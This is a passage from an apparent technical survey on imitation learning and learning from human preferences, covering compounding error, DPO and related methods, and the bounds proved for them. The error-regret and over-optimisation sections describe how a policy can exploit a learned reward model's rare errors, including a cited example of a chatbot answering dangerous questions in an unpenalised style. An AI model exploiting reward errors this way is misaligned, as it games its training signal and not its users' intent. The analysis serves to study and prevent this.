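Varied recordings can remove the problem without any change to the policy. If the expert corrects deviations and its states are spread smoothly in every direction, plain cloning's return falls short of the expert's by an amount that grows only linearly with H for a given training error, apart from a term for states at the edge of the data. In the two-system example, if the recordings sometimes had x ≠ 0, the learner could see how the expert responds and which system it is in.

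Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the hard environment from their proof. As they trained a cloned policy, its error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse when run in the environment. Random actions did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run, because the environment is stable by itself. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better than plain cloning. Executing several actions in a row without looking at the state did better still and avoided exponential growth in error. These tests confirm the mechanism, but they cannot show how often real tasks have this structure.

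### Rounding the actions

Many robot policies round each action to one of a finite list of values, so that a network can predict actions the way a language model predicts words. This is called quantization, and it makes the logarithmic loss usable again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the gap when every candidate policy's action probabilities change only slightly between nearby states and disturbances fade exponentially under the expert. For stochastic experts whose rounded policy is in Π, the gap is of order

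H · √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + H² · ε_q

where ε_q is the average distance between the expert's actions and their rounded versions. The square-root term is the usual sampling error. The rounding term contains H² because each of the H steps has a chance proportional to ε_q of setting off a different action, which can cost up to H.

Ignoring constants, with a million candidates, 100 steps, ε_q = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 4.1 for 10,000 recordings and 0.41 for a million recordings. The rounding term is 10 in both cases.

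Cao and Xie also prove lower bounds of order H(1/n + ε_q) for deterministic experts and H(1/√n + ε_q) for stochastic ones. They assume that the learner builds its policy for each step without using later parts of the recordings. The sampling and rounding errors add up, so neither unlimited data nor perfect rounding is enough to remove both. For the numbers above, the unavoidable rounding error is only about 0.1, a hundredth of the upper bound.

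A deterministic policy cannot meet the smoothness condition unless it is constant, because the probability of an action jumps from 1 to 0. Cao and Xie use a weaker condition that ignores small changes in the action. If action errors of size r can move the state by at most c·r, and the expert's action changes by at most L times any change in the state, then with evenly sized bins their condition amounts to L·c < 1, and the rounding term becomes linear in H. The exponential lower bound does not apply, because a rounded policy is a step function. In the two-system example, such a policy can apply zero action to small deviations and let the system return to zero by itself.

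The method of rounding also affects the gap. Some systems learn their list of values from data, and Cao and Xie construct a case where such a quantizer has a tiny average error on the expert's actions but produces a gap proportional to H. Unlike fixed bins, a learned quantizer can round nearby actions to distant values, and the resulting jump takes the learner into states where rounding works badly.

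### Acting on old observations

In action chunking, a policy predicts the next k actions from one observation and executes them without a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compare this with choosing each action from the current observation. They assume deterministic dynamics in which a change in the state or action changes the next state by no more than the same amount, and they assume similar limits on the policies and the reward.

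If a policy observes the state at every step, a deviation of δ can change its action by δ, which can increase the deviation to 2δ. A chunked policy chooses all k actions from the state at the start of the chunk, where the deviation is δ, so each step adds at most δ and the deviation after k steps is at most (k+1)δ. With an action error of ε, the worst-case gap over H steps is of order 2^H · ε without chunking and at most of order (k+1)^{H/k} · ε with it.

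For H = 20 and k = 5, the factor is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 without chunking and 6⁴ = 1,296 with it. Chunking makes the bound about 800 times smaller, but when the total reward is at most 1, the bound is only informative if ε is below roughly 0.0008. Longer chunks reduce the factor more, to 21 for a single chunk of 20 actions, but the learner must then predict actions 20 steps ahead with the same accuracy.

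Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step from the observation k steps earlier. Older observations help because the learner had drifted less when it made them. Making fewer decisions cannot explain the bound, since a delayed policy makes as many as an ordinary one. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, so it does not account for the loss from reacting late to an unexpected event.

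On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that used the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. Reduced compounding of errors explains only part of these differences. Human demonstrators often paused, for example before pulling a drawer open, and the current image does not show how long a pause has lasted. Their actions were easiest to predict from images taken ten steps earlier.

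Delayed policies sometimes did worse than chunking. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task, they succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for chunking and 28.0% for ordinary policies. Lazzati and colleagues think chunking also works like an ensemble, because it combines predictions made from observations of different ages. A policy that drew its delay at random at each step reached 71.8%, which supports this explanation.

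### Stopping when the environment has changed

All these results assume the learner acts in the environment where the expert was recorded. In a different environment, policies that fit those recordings equally well may choose different actions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the learner stop when it can no longer predict what the expert would do. The learner has recordings of states and actions from the training environment, but only the same expert's states from the test environment. Public dashcam footage from another city is an example of state-only data.

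For deterministic policies, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. It keeps every policy in Π that agrees with all the recorded actions, and picks one of them as the base policy.
2. From the other policies it has kept, it selects a small set of validators that tend to disagree with the base policy early on the test recordings.
3. In use, it follows the base policy until any validator would choose a different action, and then stops.

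If Π contains the expert's policy, step 1 keeps that policy. As in the trajectory bounds, the base policy incurs the same costs as the expert until they first disagree. The risk is that the expert would disagree with the base policy before any validator does. Checking every policy that fits the recordings would prevent this, but the learner might then stop all the time.

A few validators are enough, by symmetry. Among K + 1 policies drawn independently from the same distribution, any particular one has at most a 1/(K+1) chance of disagreeing strictly before all the others. The minimax theorem extends this from random policies to every policy that fits the recordings. The number of validators therefore depends on the tolerated rate of late stops, η, and not on the size of Π or the length of the episode.

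With m training recordings and n test recordings, Goel and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ the learner stops in at most a fraction Z/m of training episodes, where

Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) · ln|Π| + ln(5/δ)

In the test environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost up to the same stopping rule by at most

C_max · (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

where C_max is the largest possible cost of an episode. This leaves out a small term for imperfect computation. With a million candidate policies, a million recordings of each kind, η = 0.02 and 95% confidence, the learner stops in at most 1% of training episodes, and its excess cost before stopping is at most 7% of C_max. For stochastic policies, the algorithm adds up small differences in action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold, but the guarantees improve more slowly with data.

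The guarantee does not cover what happens after the learner stops. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway has no excess cost under this definition, even if another car hits it a second later. The learner could also stop at the first step of every test episode and have zero excess cost. If the task gives a reward at each step, such a learner receives nothing while the expert may receive a great deal, so the result does not bound the value gap J(π_E) − J(π).

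The theorem also does not limit how often the learner stops in the test environment. Goel and colleagues can bound that rate only by Z/m plus the total variation distance between the expert's state trajectories in the two environments. If the environments share no states, the distance is 1, so the bound is useless.

In the experiments, the expert takes over when the learner stops, so the results cover the whole episode, including the expert's part. On a pendulum made 40% heavier than in training, this arrangement recovered 99.8% of the difference in return between the expert and a learner that never stopped. The learner handed over in 2.4% of training episodes. On a walking robot with its motor torque cut to 40%, the arrangement recovered 51% of the difference. After a single shove at the start of the walk, it recovered none, because the later states resembled those in training and the validators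 disagreed little.

### When other agents respond

An environment can also change because other agents respond to the learner. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) use recordings of several players, each with its own reward, to learn a policy for every player. They assume that the recorded experts play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can increase its return by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap of the learned policies is the most that any one player could gain by such a change, so a large gap means that a player can exploit the others.

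Even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour can have a large Nash gap. In one example, a visitor and a guard play a game in which the visitor starts outside and at each step either waits or walks to a gate. If the visitor reaches the gate, the guard either locks it, which ends the game, or leaves it open, in which case the visitor takes 1 from the guard at every later step. All other rewards are 0. In the expert pair, the guard would always lock the gate, so the visitor gains nothing by walking to it and always waits.

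The recordings show only a visitor waiting outside. A learner can reproduce them exactly and still leave the gate open, because it has no data about the gate. The learner's occupancy measure then equals the experts', so the value gap is zero for both players under every reward function. But a visitor who walks to the gate instead of waiting gains γ²/(1−γ), or about 98 when γ = 0.99.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves this kind of result with a game in which both players receive the same reward and one player can gain H − 2 over H steps by deviating. The value gap depends only on states that the players reach when they all follow the learned policies, but the gain from deviating also depends on what the others would do in states that only a deviation reaches. No learner can get this information from recordings that don't include those states. *Learning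 Equilibria from Data* (2025) constructs games in which every non-interactive learner has a Nash gap of order 1/(1−γ).

If the experts visit every state, matching their occupancy measure exactly gives a Nash gap of zero. Matching only how often they visit each state does not guarantee this. Bergerault and colleagues give a three-state game in which it leaves a Nash gap of at least 5/3 · 1/(1−γ). The largest possible gap is 2/(1−γ) for rewards between −1 and 1.

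With imperfect matching, the bound depends on how sharply a player's best policy changes when the others' policies change slightly. If each expert's policy is best whatever the others do, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

Nash gap ≤ 2nε / (1−γ)²

for n players. Here ε is the largest average error of any player over the experts' states, measured by summing the absolute differences in action probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. With two players, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40 out of a possible 200.

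Without this assumption, the bound uses 2nε + δ(ε) in place of 2nε, where δ(ε) is the largest change in a player's best policy that errors of size ε can cause. This can be very pessimistic. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the experts play each move a third of the time. If a learned player chooses rock 0.1 percentage points too often and scissors 0.1 percentage points too rarely, the opponent's only best reply is to play paper every time. This change of policy gives δ = 4/3, so the bound at γ = 0.99 is over 13,000. The opponent gains only 0.002 per step, or 0.2 in total.

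Tang and colleagues describe two ways to limit how much more a player can gain by deviating from the learner than by deviating from the expert. If the expert visits every state with probability at least β, cloning limits this extra gain to the order of εμH/β, where μ is the recoverability. One of their algorithms removes the factor 1/β by giving more weight to recorded states that a deviating player would reach often. The other asks the expert about the states that deviations lead to. In the game above, β is 0, so only the second algorithm would work, and a single question about the gate would be enough.

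## Learning from preferences when only reward differences are observed

Comparisons give a learner information about the reward that demonstrations alone do not. The learner can therefore aim to beat the policy that produced the outcomes instead of only matching it. The gap becomes J(π_c) − J(π), where the comparator π_c is any policy whose return the learner is meant to match, though the learner still cannot compute either return.

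### What comparisons identify

Most analyses assume the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, a person prefers a with probability

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z})

A response is preferred 50% of the time when its reward equals the other's, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes none of these probabilities. For example, two responses worth 0.2 and 0.7 have the same choice probabilities as two worth 0.5 and 1.0, so we cannot distinguish the two cases with any number of comparisons. We therefore cannot identify the return of any policy from comparisons alone.

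The difference between two policies' returns is identifiable. Both policies face the same prompts, so the shift c(x) adds the same amount to each return and cancels in the difference. Enough comparisons can show that a learner's return is 0.1 higher than that of the model it started from, but not whether either model is good.

The inferred size of a reward difference depends on the assumed formula for σ. If people choose more erratically than the model assumes, so that the true probability is σ(z/2), a 73% preference means a difference of 2 rather than 1. If people always agree about a pair, their choices show only which response is better.

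### Planning relative to a reference distribution

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build these limits into their algorithm, FREEHAND. The learner has N pairs of trajectories with a person's choice for each pair, and a class of reward functions that contains the true one. A reward function may score a trajectory as a whole. When the learner knows the transitions, FREEHAND has three steps:

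1. It finds the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. It keeps every reward function that makes them nearly as probable.
3. It picks the policy π that maximises the smallest value of J_r(π) − E_ref[r] over the rewards it has kept.

J_r(π) is the return of policy π under reward r, and E_ref[r] is the average of r over a reference distribution of trajectories. This is the earlier worst-case argument, applied to a class of rewards that the data have narrowed.

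Without the reference term, an arbitrary constant could determine which reward counts as the worst. Suppose FREEHAND has kept two rewards. Under the first, a policy earns 0.2 and the reference earns 0.1. Under the second, the policy earns 0.7 and the reference earns 0.9. The policy's return is lower under the first reward, but the comparisons give information only about the differences between the policy and the reference, +0.1 and −0.2, so the second reward is the worst case.

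Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two distributions that supplied the recorded pairs as the reference. A policy that reproduces it scores zero under every reward, so FREEHAND's choice scores at least zero under all the rewards it has kept. If those include the true one, its return is at least the reference's. For a general comparator, Zhan and colleagues prove that with high probability

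J(π_c) − J(π) ≤ constant · C · κ · √(ln(𝒩/p) / N)

where 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class and p is the probability that the bound fails. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the comparator. It is the largest ratio, over the reward class, between the error in the comparator's estimated advantage over the reference and the typical error on the recorded pairs.

The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. It is about 5 if a trajectory's reward lies between 0 and 1, and about 22,000 if it lies between 0 and 10. At a reward difference of either 10 or 12, people prefer the higher-reward trajectory more than 99.99% of the time, so thousands of comparisons barely distinguish the two differences.

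The data must also cover whole trajectories, not just single steps. Suppose a task has two steps with a choice of 0 or 1 at each, and the recorded trajectories are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers, which people find equally good. Choosing 1 might earn ½ at each step and choosing 0 nothing, or the other way round. Both recorded trajectories are worth ½ under either reward, so the data are the same, but (1, 1) is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. A learner that saw the reward of each step would know which choice earns more. Zhan and colleagues prove in general that step-by-step coverage is not enough, and that a coverage coefficient of C for single steps can correspond to C^H for trajectories of H steps. For C = 2 and H = 20, C^H is about a million.

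Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that Step 3 of FREEHAND is computationally hard. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes the approach as unscalable for language models because it requires constructing explicit sets of plausible rewards and then finding a policy with the best worst-case performance over them.

### How reward error becomes a gap

Practical methods usually fit one reward r̂ and optimise it. Write Ĵ for the return under r̂ and split the gap into three parts:

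J(π_c) − J(π) = [J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

As with a true reward slightly outside the assumed class, an error of at most δ for every state and action changes each return by at most δ/(1−γ), which limits the outer brackets. The middle bracket is at most zero if π is optimal for r̂. The gap is therefore at most

2δ / (1−γ)

This bound has one factor of the effective horizon, while the bound for behaviour cloning has two. An error in the reward does not change which states a given policy visits, so it adds up over steps but does not compound. The bound is tight because if two actions are always available and earn 2δ and 0, a fitted reward of δ for both is within the tolerance, and the learner may take the worse action forever. Adding the same constant to r̂ everywhere does not change how it ranks policies, so comparisons can in principle provide all the accuracy the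 bound requires.

Analyses of language models usually treat a whole response as a single action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, justify this by noting that the state is just the text so far and that each new token changes it predictably. With only one step, discounting has no effect and the bound is 2δ.

Accuracy to within δ on every response is more than supervised learning can provide. A reward model can be accurate on average over the responses in its training data, which come from some policy π_data. The average error over the learner's own responses is then at most

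(largest value of π(a | x)/π_data(a | x)) · (average error over the data)

The ratio in this bound measures coverage. Suppose one response to a prompt has probability 0.001 in the data and a true reward of 0, and all the others have a true reward of 0.99. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the rare response a reward of 1, so its average error over the data is 0.001. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the rare response, and loses 0.99. The ratio is 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 times 0.001, or 1, which is close to the actual loss.

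Such errors are hard to avoid when there are many rare responses. Suppose 1,000 of them each appear in three comparisons, and each has a true reward 1 lower than the responses it is compared with. Each has about a 2% chance of winning all three, so about 19 will do so. An optimiser that searches for the highest estimated reward is likely to find one of these.

Coverage also applies to prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the mismatch between policies separately from the mismatch between the prompts people labelled and those the model receives in use, because the two mismatches have different causes and remedies.

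### Error-regret mismatch

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this combination of low error and high loss an error-regret mismatch. Fluri, Lang and colleagues define regret as the gap between the best policy's return and the learner's, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. They call a data distribution safe for a chosen error ε and regret L if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

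Their positive theorem covers any data distribution that gives some probability to every state-action pair. For every L above 0, a small enough ε makes such a distribution safe. With errors measured as a fraction of the reward's range, it is enough that

ε < (1−γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · d_min · L

where d_min is the probability of the least likely pair. No condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2. If returns span their full possible range, the discount factor cancels, and the threshold is d_min·L/√2. For d_min = 0.001 and L = 0.1 that is 0.00007, well below the error of 0.001 in the example. With a million state-action pairs, d_min cannot exceed one in a million, so the threshold is at most 0.00000007.

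For a fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and visits only pairs whose total probability in the data is below ε. A reward model can overrate all those pairs while barely increasing its average error. If at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L and share no pairs, every data distribution is unsafe. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough, because they cannot each have more than 1% of the total probability. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that can answer a dangerous question in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data may include penalised examples of harmful answers in ordinary prose but almost none in that style.

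These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri calls them weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. However, the positive theorem assumes that training can make the error small enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if no reward model in the class is exact, the one that best fits the starting policy's responses fits less well as the policy changes. Even unlimited comparisons and practice may then fail to produce the best policy.

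### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers try to limit the problem by keeping the learner close to its starting model, π_ref. The usual objective is

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the average of ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over the learner's responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective is

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · e^{r(x, a)/β} / Z(x)

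where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The penalty helps if β is large enough. Suppose again that a rare response has probability 0.001, a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1, but that every other response is worth 0.5. With β = 0.5, the optimised policy gives the rare response 0.3% of the time. This rises to 13% with β = 0.1 and 96% with β = 0.05.

Fluri and colleagues prove that, in regularised optimisation, a small enough reward error guarantees that the learner's regret is below the starting policy's, provided that the data cover every pair and the starting policy is not already optimal for the regularised objective. But they also prove that, for any fixed error and penalty strength, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives low enough probability to everything a worst possible policy would do. The same applies to the standard procedure with Bradley–Terry comparisons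 and a KL penalty, if every prompt has a bad response that the starting model is very unlikely to give. The reward model can overrate this response by enough to outweigh the penalty, and however extreme the overrating, its predicted choice probabilities are wrong only for the few comparisons that contain the response.

### DPO and the two gaps

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

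r(x, a) = β ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, like the shift c(x). What remains is a formula for the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the policy alone:

σ( β ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − β ln(π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)) )

DPO chooses the policy that maximises the product of these probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and people prefer the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 0.5, DPO makes the first response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second, so the trained model gives it 88% of the time.

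Guarantees for DPO and similar methods often bound the gap in J_β, not the gap in return. The two are related by

J(π_c) − J(π) = [J_β(π_c) − J_β(π)] + β · [KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

A policy can have a small regularised gap to the comparator and still have a much lower return. Suppose the comparator always gives a response that has probability 0.001 under the starting model, so its KL divergence from that model is 6.9. With β = 0.1, the comparator's penalty is 0.69. If the reward for that response is 0.69 higher than for every other response, the starting model has almost no regularised gap to the comparator, but its return is about 0.69 lower.

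The regularised gap can also be much larger than the gap in return. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can produce a policy whose regularised objective is minus infinity, even when its implied reward is accurate on average over the data. In their example, the policy gives some probability to a response that the starting model never produces, which makes the KL divergence infinite. For a mean squared reward error of 0.0001 and β = 0.1, that probability is only 9.5%. The policy otherwise behaves like the regularised optimum, so its return is below the optimum's by at most 9.5% of the difference between the best and worst rewards.

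In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) studies tasks with random transitions and observed rewards, and shows that the regularised gap to the optimum is exactly β times the KL divergence between the learner's trajectories and the optimum's. The discount factor matters again here, because for fixed coverage the worst-case number of samples needed grows with the cube of the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies that number by a thousand.

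### Covering one comparator or every policy

The earlier split of the gap shows why some methods need much broader data than others. The bracket J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c) depends on reward errors on the comparator's responses, which the data can cover if the comparator is chosen sensibly. The bracket Ĵ(π) − J(π) depends on reward errors on the learner's responses. Optimisation pushes the learner towards responses whose reward the model overestimates, so bounding this bracket in advance requires data that cover every policy the learner might learn.

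A pessimistic learner avoids this by using a reward estimate that is, with high probability, never too high. The learner's bracket is then at most zero, and only the comparator's errors remain. The coverage coefficient of a policy is

C^π = average of π(a | x)/π_data(a | x) over the responses of π

Suppose the data contain three responses with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. For a comparator that always gives the second response, C^π is 1/0.93, or about 1.1. Covering every policy includes covering the one that always gives the third response, for which C^π is 1/0.03, or about 33.

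DPO needs the broader kind of coverage. When π_data is the starting model, Song and colleagues bound DPO's regularised gap by the product of a constant, the largest ratio π/π_ref over all policies and responses, and the root-mean-square reward error. They contrast DPO with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model with bounded output, which cannot move arbitrarily far from the starting model, so only policies within a certain KL divergence of it matter. The advantage can be small in practice, because with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, π/π_ref can still reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

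Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak, and replace it with one based on C^π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error over the responses of π is at most √(C^π · m), where m is the mean squared error over the data. This bound is at most β·C^π + m/(4β). Subtracting β·C^π from a policy's estimated return therefore accounts for the error the policy might be exploiting, except for m/(4β), which is the same for every policy.

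Their algorithm, χPO, needs little more than one change to DPO, from the logarithm ln z to z + ln z, where z is π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x). This limits how strongly the optimal policy can favour a response. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, z can reach only about 11, instead of 22,000. For a suitable β, Huang and colleagues prove that with high probability the gap in return, not in J_β, is at most a constant times

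V_max · e^{2R_max} · √(C^{π_c} · ln(|Π|/p) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, R_max is the largest reward, and V_max limits the reward differences that the candidate policies can imply. The class Π must contain the best policy for the modified objective. The best β depends on C^{π_c}, which the learner does not know. If β is chosen without knowing C^{π_c}, the bound contains C^{π_c} instead of its square root. The theorem also assumes that the starting model generated the data.

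Huang and colleagues also examine DPO+SFT, a simpler remedy that adds an ordinary imitation loss to DPO. They show that it can fail when the policy class is not convex. Existing guarantees for the method assume convexity, which language models do not satisfy.

Whether a KL penalty can replace pessimism depends on its strength, β. Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of a single comparator is not enough for ordinary KL-regularised training. Liu constructs a one-step problem with many rarely seen actions, where the data cover the optimum well. For small β, optimising the estimated reward fails on this problem and a pessimistic method succeeds. Liu's example has observed rewards, so it does not settle the conjecture for comparisons. For the same kind of one-step problem with observed rewards, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026)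 finds that coverage of a single policy is necessary and sufficient. For comparisons, Liu cites a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues in which plain optimisation works, but the bound contains a factor exponential in the reward range divided by β.

### PEPO: pessimism without knowing the source of the data

Small models often train on comparisons between responses that larger models wrote, and the developer may have no access to the larger models' probabilities. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose PEPO for this case. It obtains pessimism from disagreement between several policies:

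1. It splits the comparisons into L separate subsets.
2. It trains one policy on each subset, using DPO with a small positive number added inside σ. A given win rate then implies a smaller reward difference.
3. It puts the policies' implied rewards on a common scale. Each is fixed only up to a shift for every prompt, so PEPO subtracts its average over the responses to that prompt in the other subsets.
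4. It gives each response the lowest implied reward that any of the L policies assigns to it, and uses the policy that is optimal for these rewards and the KL penalty.

In the theory, the number added in step 2 turns k wins in n comparisons into a win rate of k/(n+2), which matters most for rare responses. A response that won all three of its comparisons counts as winning 60% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 0.4 instead of infinity.

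Apart from the correction in step 3, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest probability under any of the L policies. Suppose two policies give three responses the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.05, 0.35). The minima are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.1, and dividing them by their sum, 0.75, gives about 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13. The response with the same probability under both policies becomes more likely, and the other two remain unlikely.

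PEPO can sample from the final policy without adding up the minima over all possible texts, which would be infeasible. It draws a response from one of the L policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. In the example, it accepts 75% of draws. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree more. A faster version takes the minimum for each next token and rescales at every step.

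For a finite set of prompts 𝒳 and responses 𝒜, Barla and colleagues state that with high probability, and up to logarithmic factors and powers of R_max, the regularised gap J_β(π_c) − J_β(π) is at most the smaller of

√( C · e^{R_max} · |𝒳| · |𝒜|² / N ) and C_∞ · e^{R_max} · |𝒳| · |𝒜|² / (βN)

Here C is the comparator's coverage coefficient, C_∞ is the largest value of the ratio π_c/π_data, and N is the number of comparisons. The bound does not depend on the coverage of other policies, and PEPO does not require C as an input. Adding β·KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) gives a bound on return.

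The published proof has a gap in the step that establishes pessimism. That step assumes that each trained policy can match the adjusted win rate of every pair of responses separately. Suppose that in a subset's three comparisons, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each adjusted win rate is 1/3, which implies a reward difference of −0.69. But a policy's implied differences around this cycle must add up to zero, so no policy can match all three. The proof also leaves the implied difference arbitrary for pairs that are not in a subset, where pessimism is most needed. Until someone repairs this step, the experiments are better evidence for PEPO than the theorem.

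Even with a complete proof, the theorem would not cover a language model. It requires the number of policies, L, to be at least 3.5 · ln(|𝒳|·|𝒜|²/p), which is 43 for 100 prompts, 10 responses and 95% confidence. For a single prompt and responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the minimum is over 7,500, and |𝒜|² makes the bound itself useless. The experiments used between two and four policies.

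The table compares the guarantees. The row for reinforcement learning refers to the version with a KL penalty and a bounded reward model.

| Method | Gap in | Data must cover | Policy that generated the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | return | the comparator | may be unknown |
| DPO | J_β | every policy | the starting model |
| Reinforcement learning | J_β | policies near the starting model | the starting model |
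| χPO | return | the comparator | the starting model |
| PEPO | J_β | the comparator | may be unknown |

A small test by Barla and colleagues shows why the last column matters. The three responses had probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03 in the data, and the second was the best. When the starting model had the same probabilities, both χPO and PEPO beat DPO. They then used a starting model that gave the best response only 0.025% of the time. χPO measures coverage by the starting model, so it treated the best response as highly uncertain and avoided it, even though that response was the most common in the data. DPO risked overrating one of the two responses that were rare in the data. PEPO found the best response, given enough data.

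The larger experiments used Llama, Zephyr and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yi-34B. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a data set in which GPT-4 rated responses by many models. Barla and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for each policy on top of one shared model, so the ensemble needed little extra memory. Another language model then compared the trained and starting models' answers to 805 prompts.

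DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when it used three policies for Llama and two for each 7B model. Adding more policies made Zephyr and Mistral worse because each policy had less data. At its best point in training, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. With Mistral, PEPO won 87.2%, against 82.8% for χPO and 72.4% for DPO+SFT. Barla and colleagues also report convincing results for Yi-34B, but their numerical comparison with χPO and DPO+SFT covers only Llama and Mistral.

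These results support the claim that agreement between policies limits overoptimisation at this scale. However, all the runs used a single random seed, and a win rate judged by another model measures neither the return nor J_β. The large experiments also used the faster token-level version. As training went on, exact sampling rejected nearly every draw, and one evaluation took about 80 hours instead of 1.25.

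### Collecting new responses

Even with pessimism, a learner trained on a fixed data set can only compete with policies that the data cover. An alternative is to sample from the learner during training. In the analysis by Song and colleagues, these online samples need no new human judgements. They are used to measure the learner's KL divergence from the starting model, which DPO controls only on the recorded responses.

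HyPO adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Full reinforcement learning had a higher win rate, but it requires a separate reward model. HyPO can help when the learner drifts towards responses outside the data, but it does not correct a wrong reward estimate for a response that the starting model gives occasionally.

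New comparisons can correct such estimates. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a version of DPO that samples pairs from the current policy in each round, gets them labeled and uses them to update the policy. A better policy produces more informative pairs, which improve the next policy. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds when policies have a simple linear form and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

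The on-policy learner needs on the order of C·ln(1/ε) comparisons to get within ε of the target policy's parameters, where C is a worst-case measure of how well the starting policy covers the target. A learner with comparisons from the starting policy alone needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, that is 4.6C against 10,000C. The target is the optimum of the regularised objective, so these counts again do not directly bound the gap in return. Kim and colleagues also require each batch to exceed a threshold proportional to C, so the first round still needs many comparisons if the starting model almost never gives a good response.

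## Bounds the learner can compute from its own demonstrations

Many of the guarantees so far depend on quantities the learner cannot observe, such as the recoverability μ or how well the data cover a comparator, so a particular learner may be unable to tell whether they guarantee it a small gap. Other bounds, such as the trajectory bound 2R · ln(|Π|/δ)/n, contain only known numbers, but have the same value whether the n demonstrations were varied or nearly identical. Before letting a robot lift patients out of bed, a hospital would want a bound that reflects the demonstrations that robot saw and the policy it learned.

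Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute such a number for any policy π. They define the policy loss under a reward function R as

L(π, R) = J_R(π*_R) − J_R(π)

where J_R is the return under R and π*_R is the best policy for R. The comparator is therefore the optimal policy for an inferred reward, not the expert. Under the true reward, the loss is the value gap plus the expert's own shortfall, so an upper limit on the loss also limits the gap. Because observation alone cannot reveal the shortfall, Brown and Niekum have to assume something about how the expert chooses its actions.

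### Sampling the rewards an expert might have

The learner knows the transitions. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, here with weights whose absolute values sum to 1.

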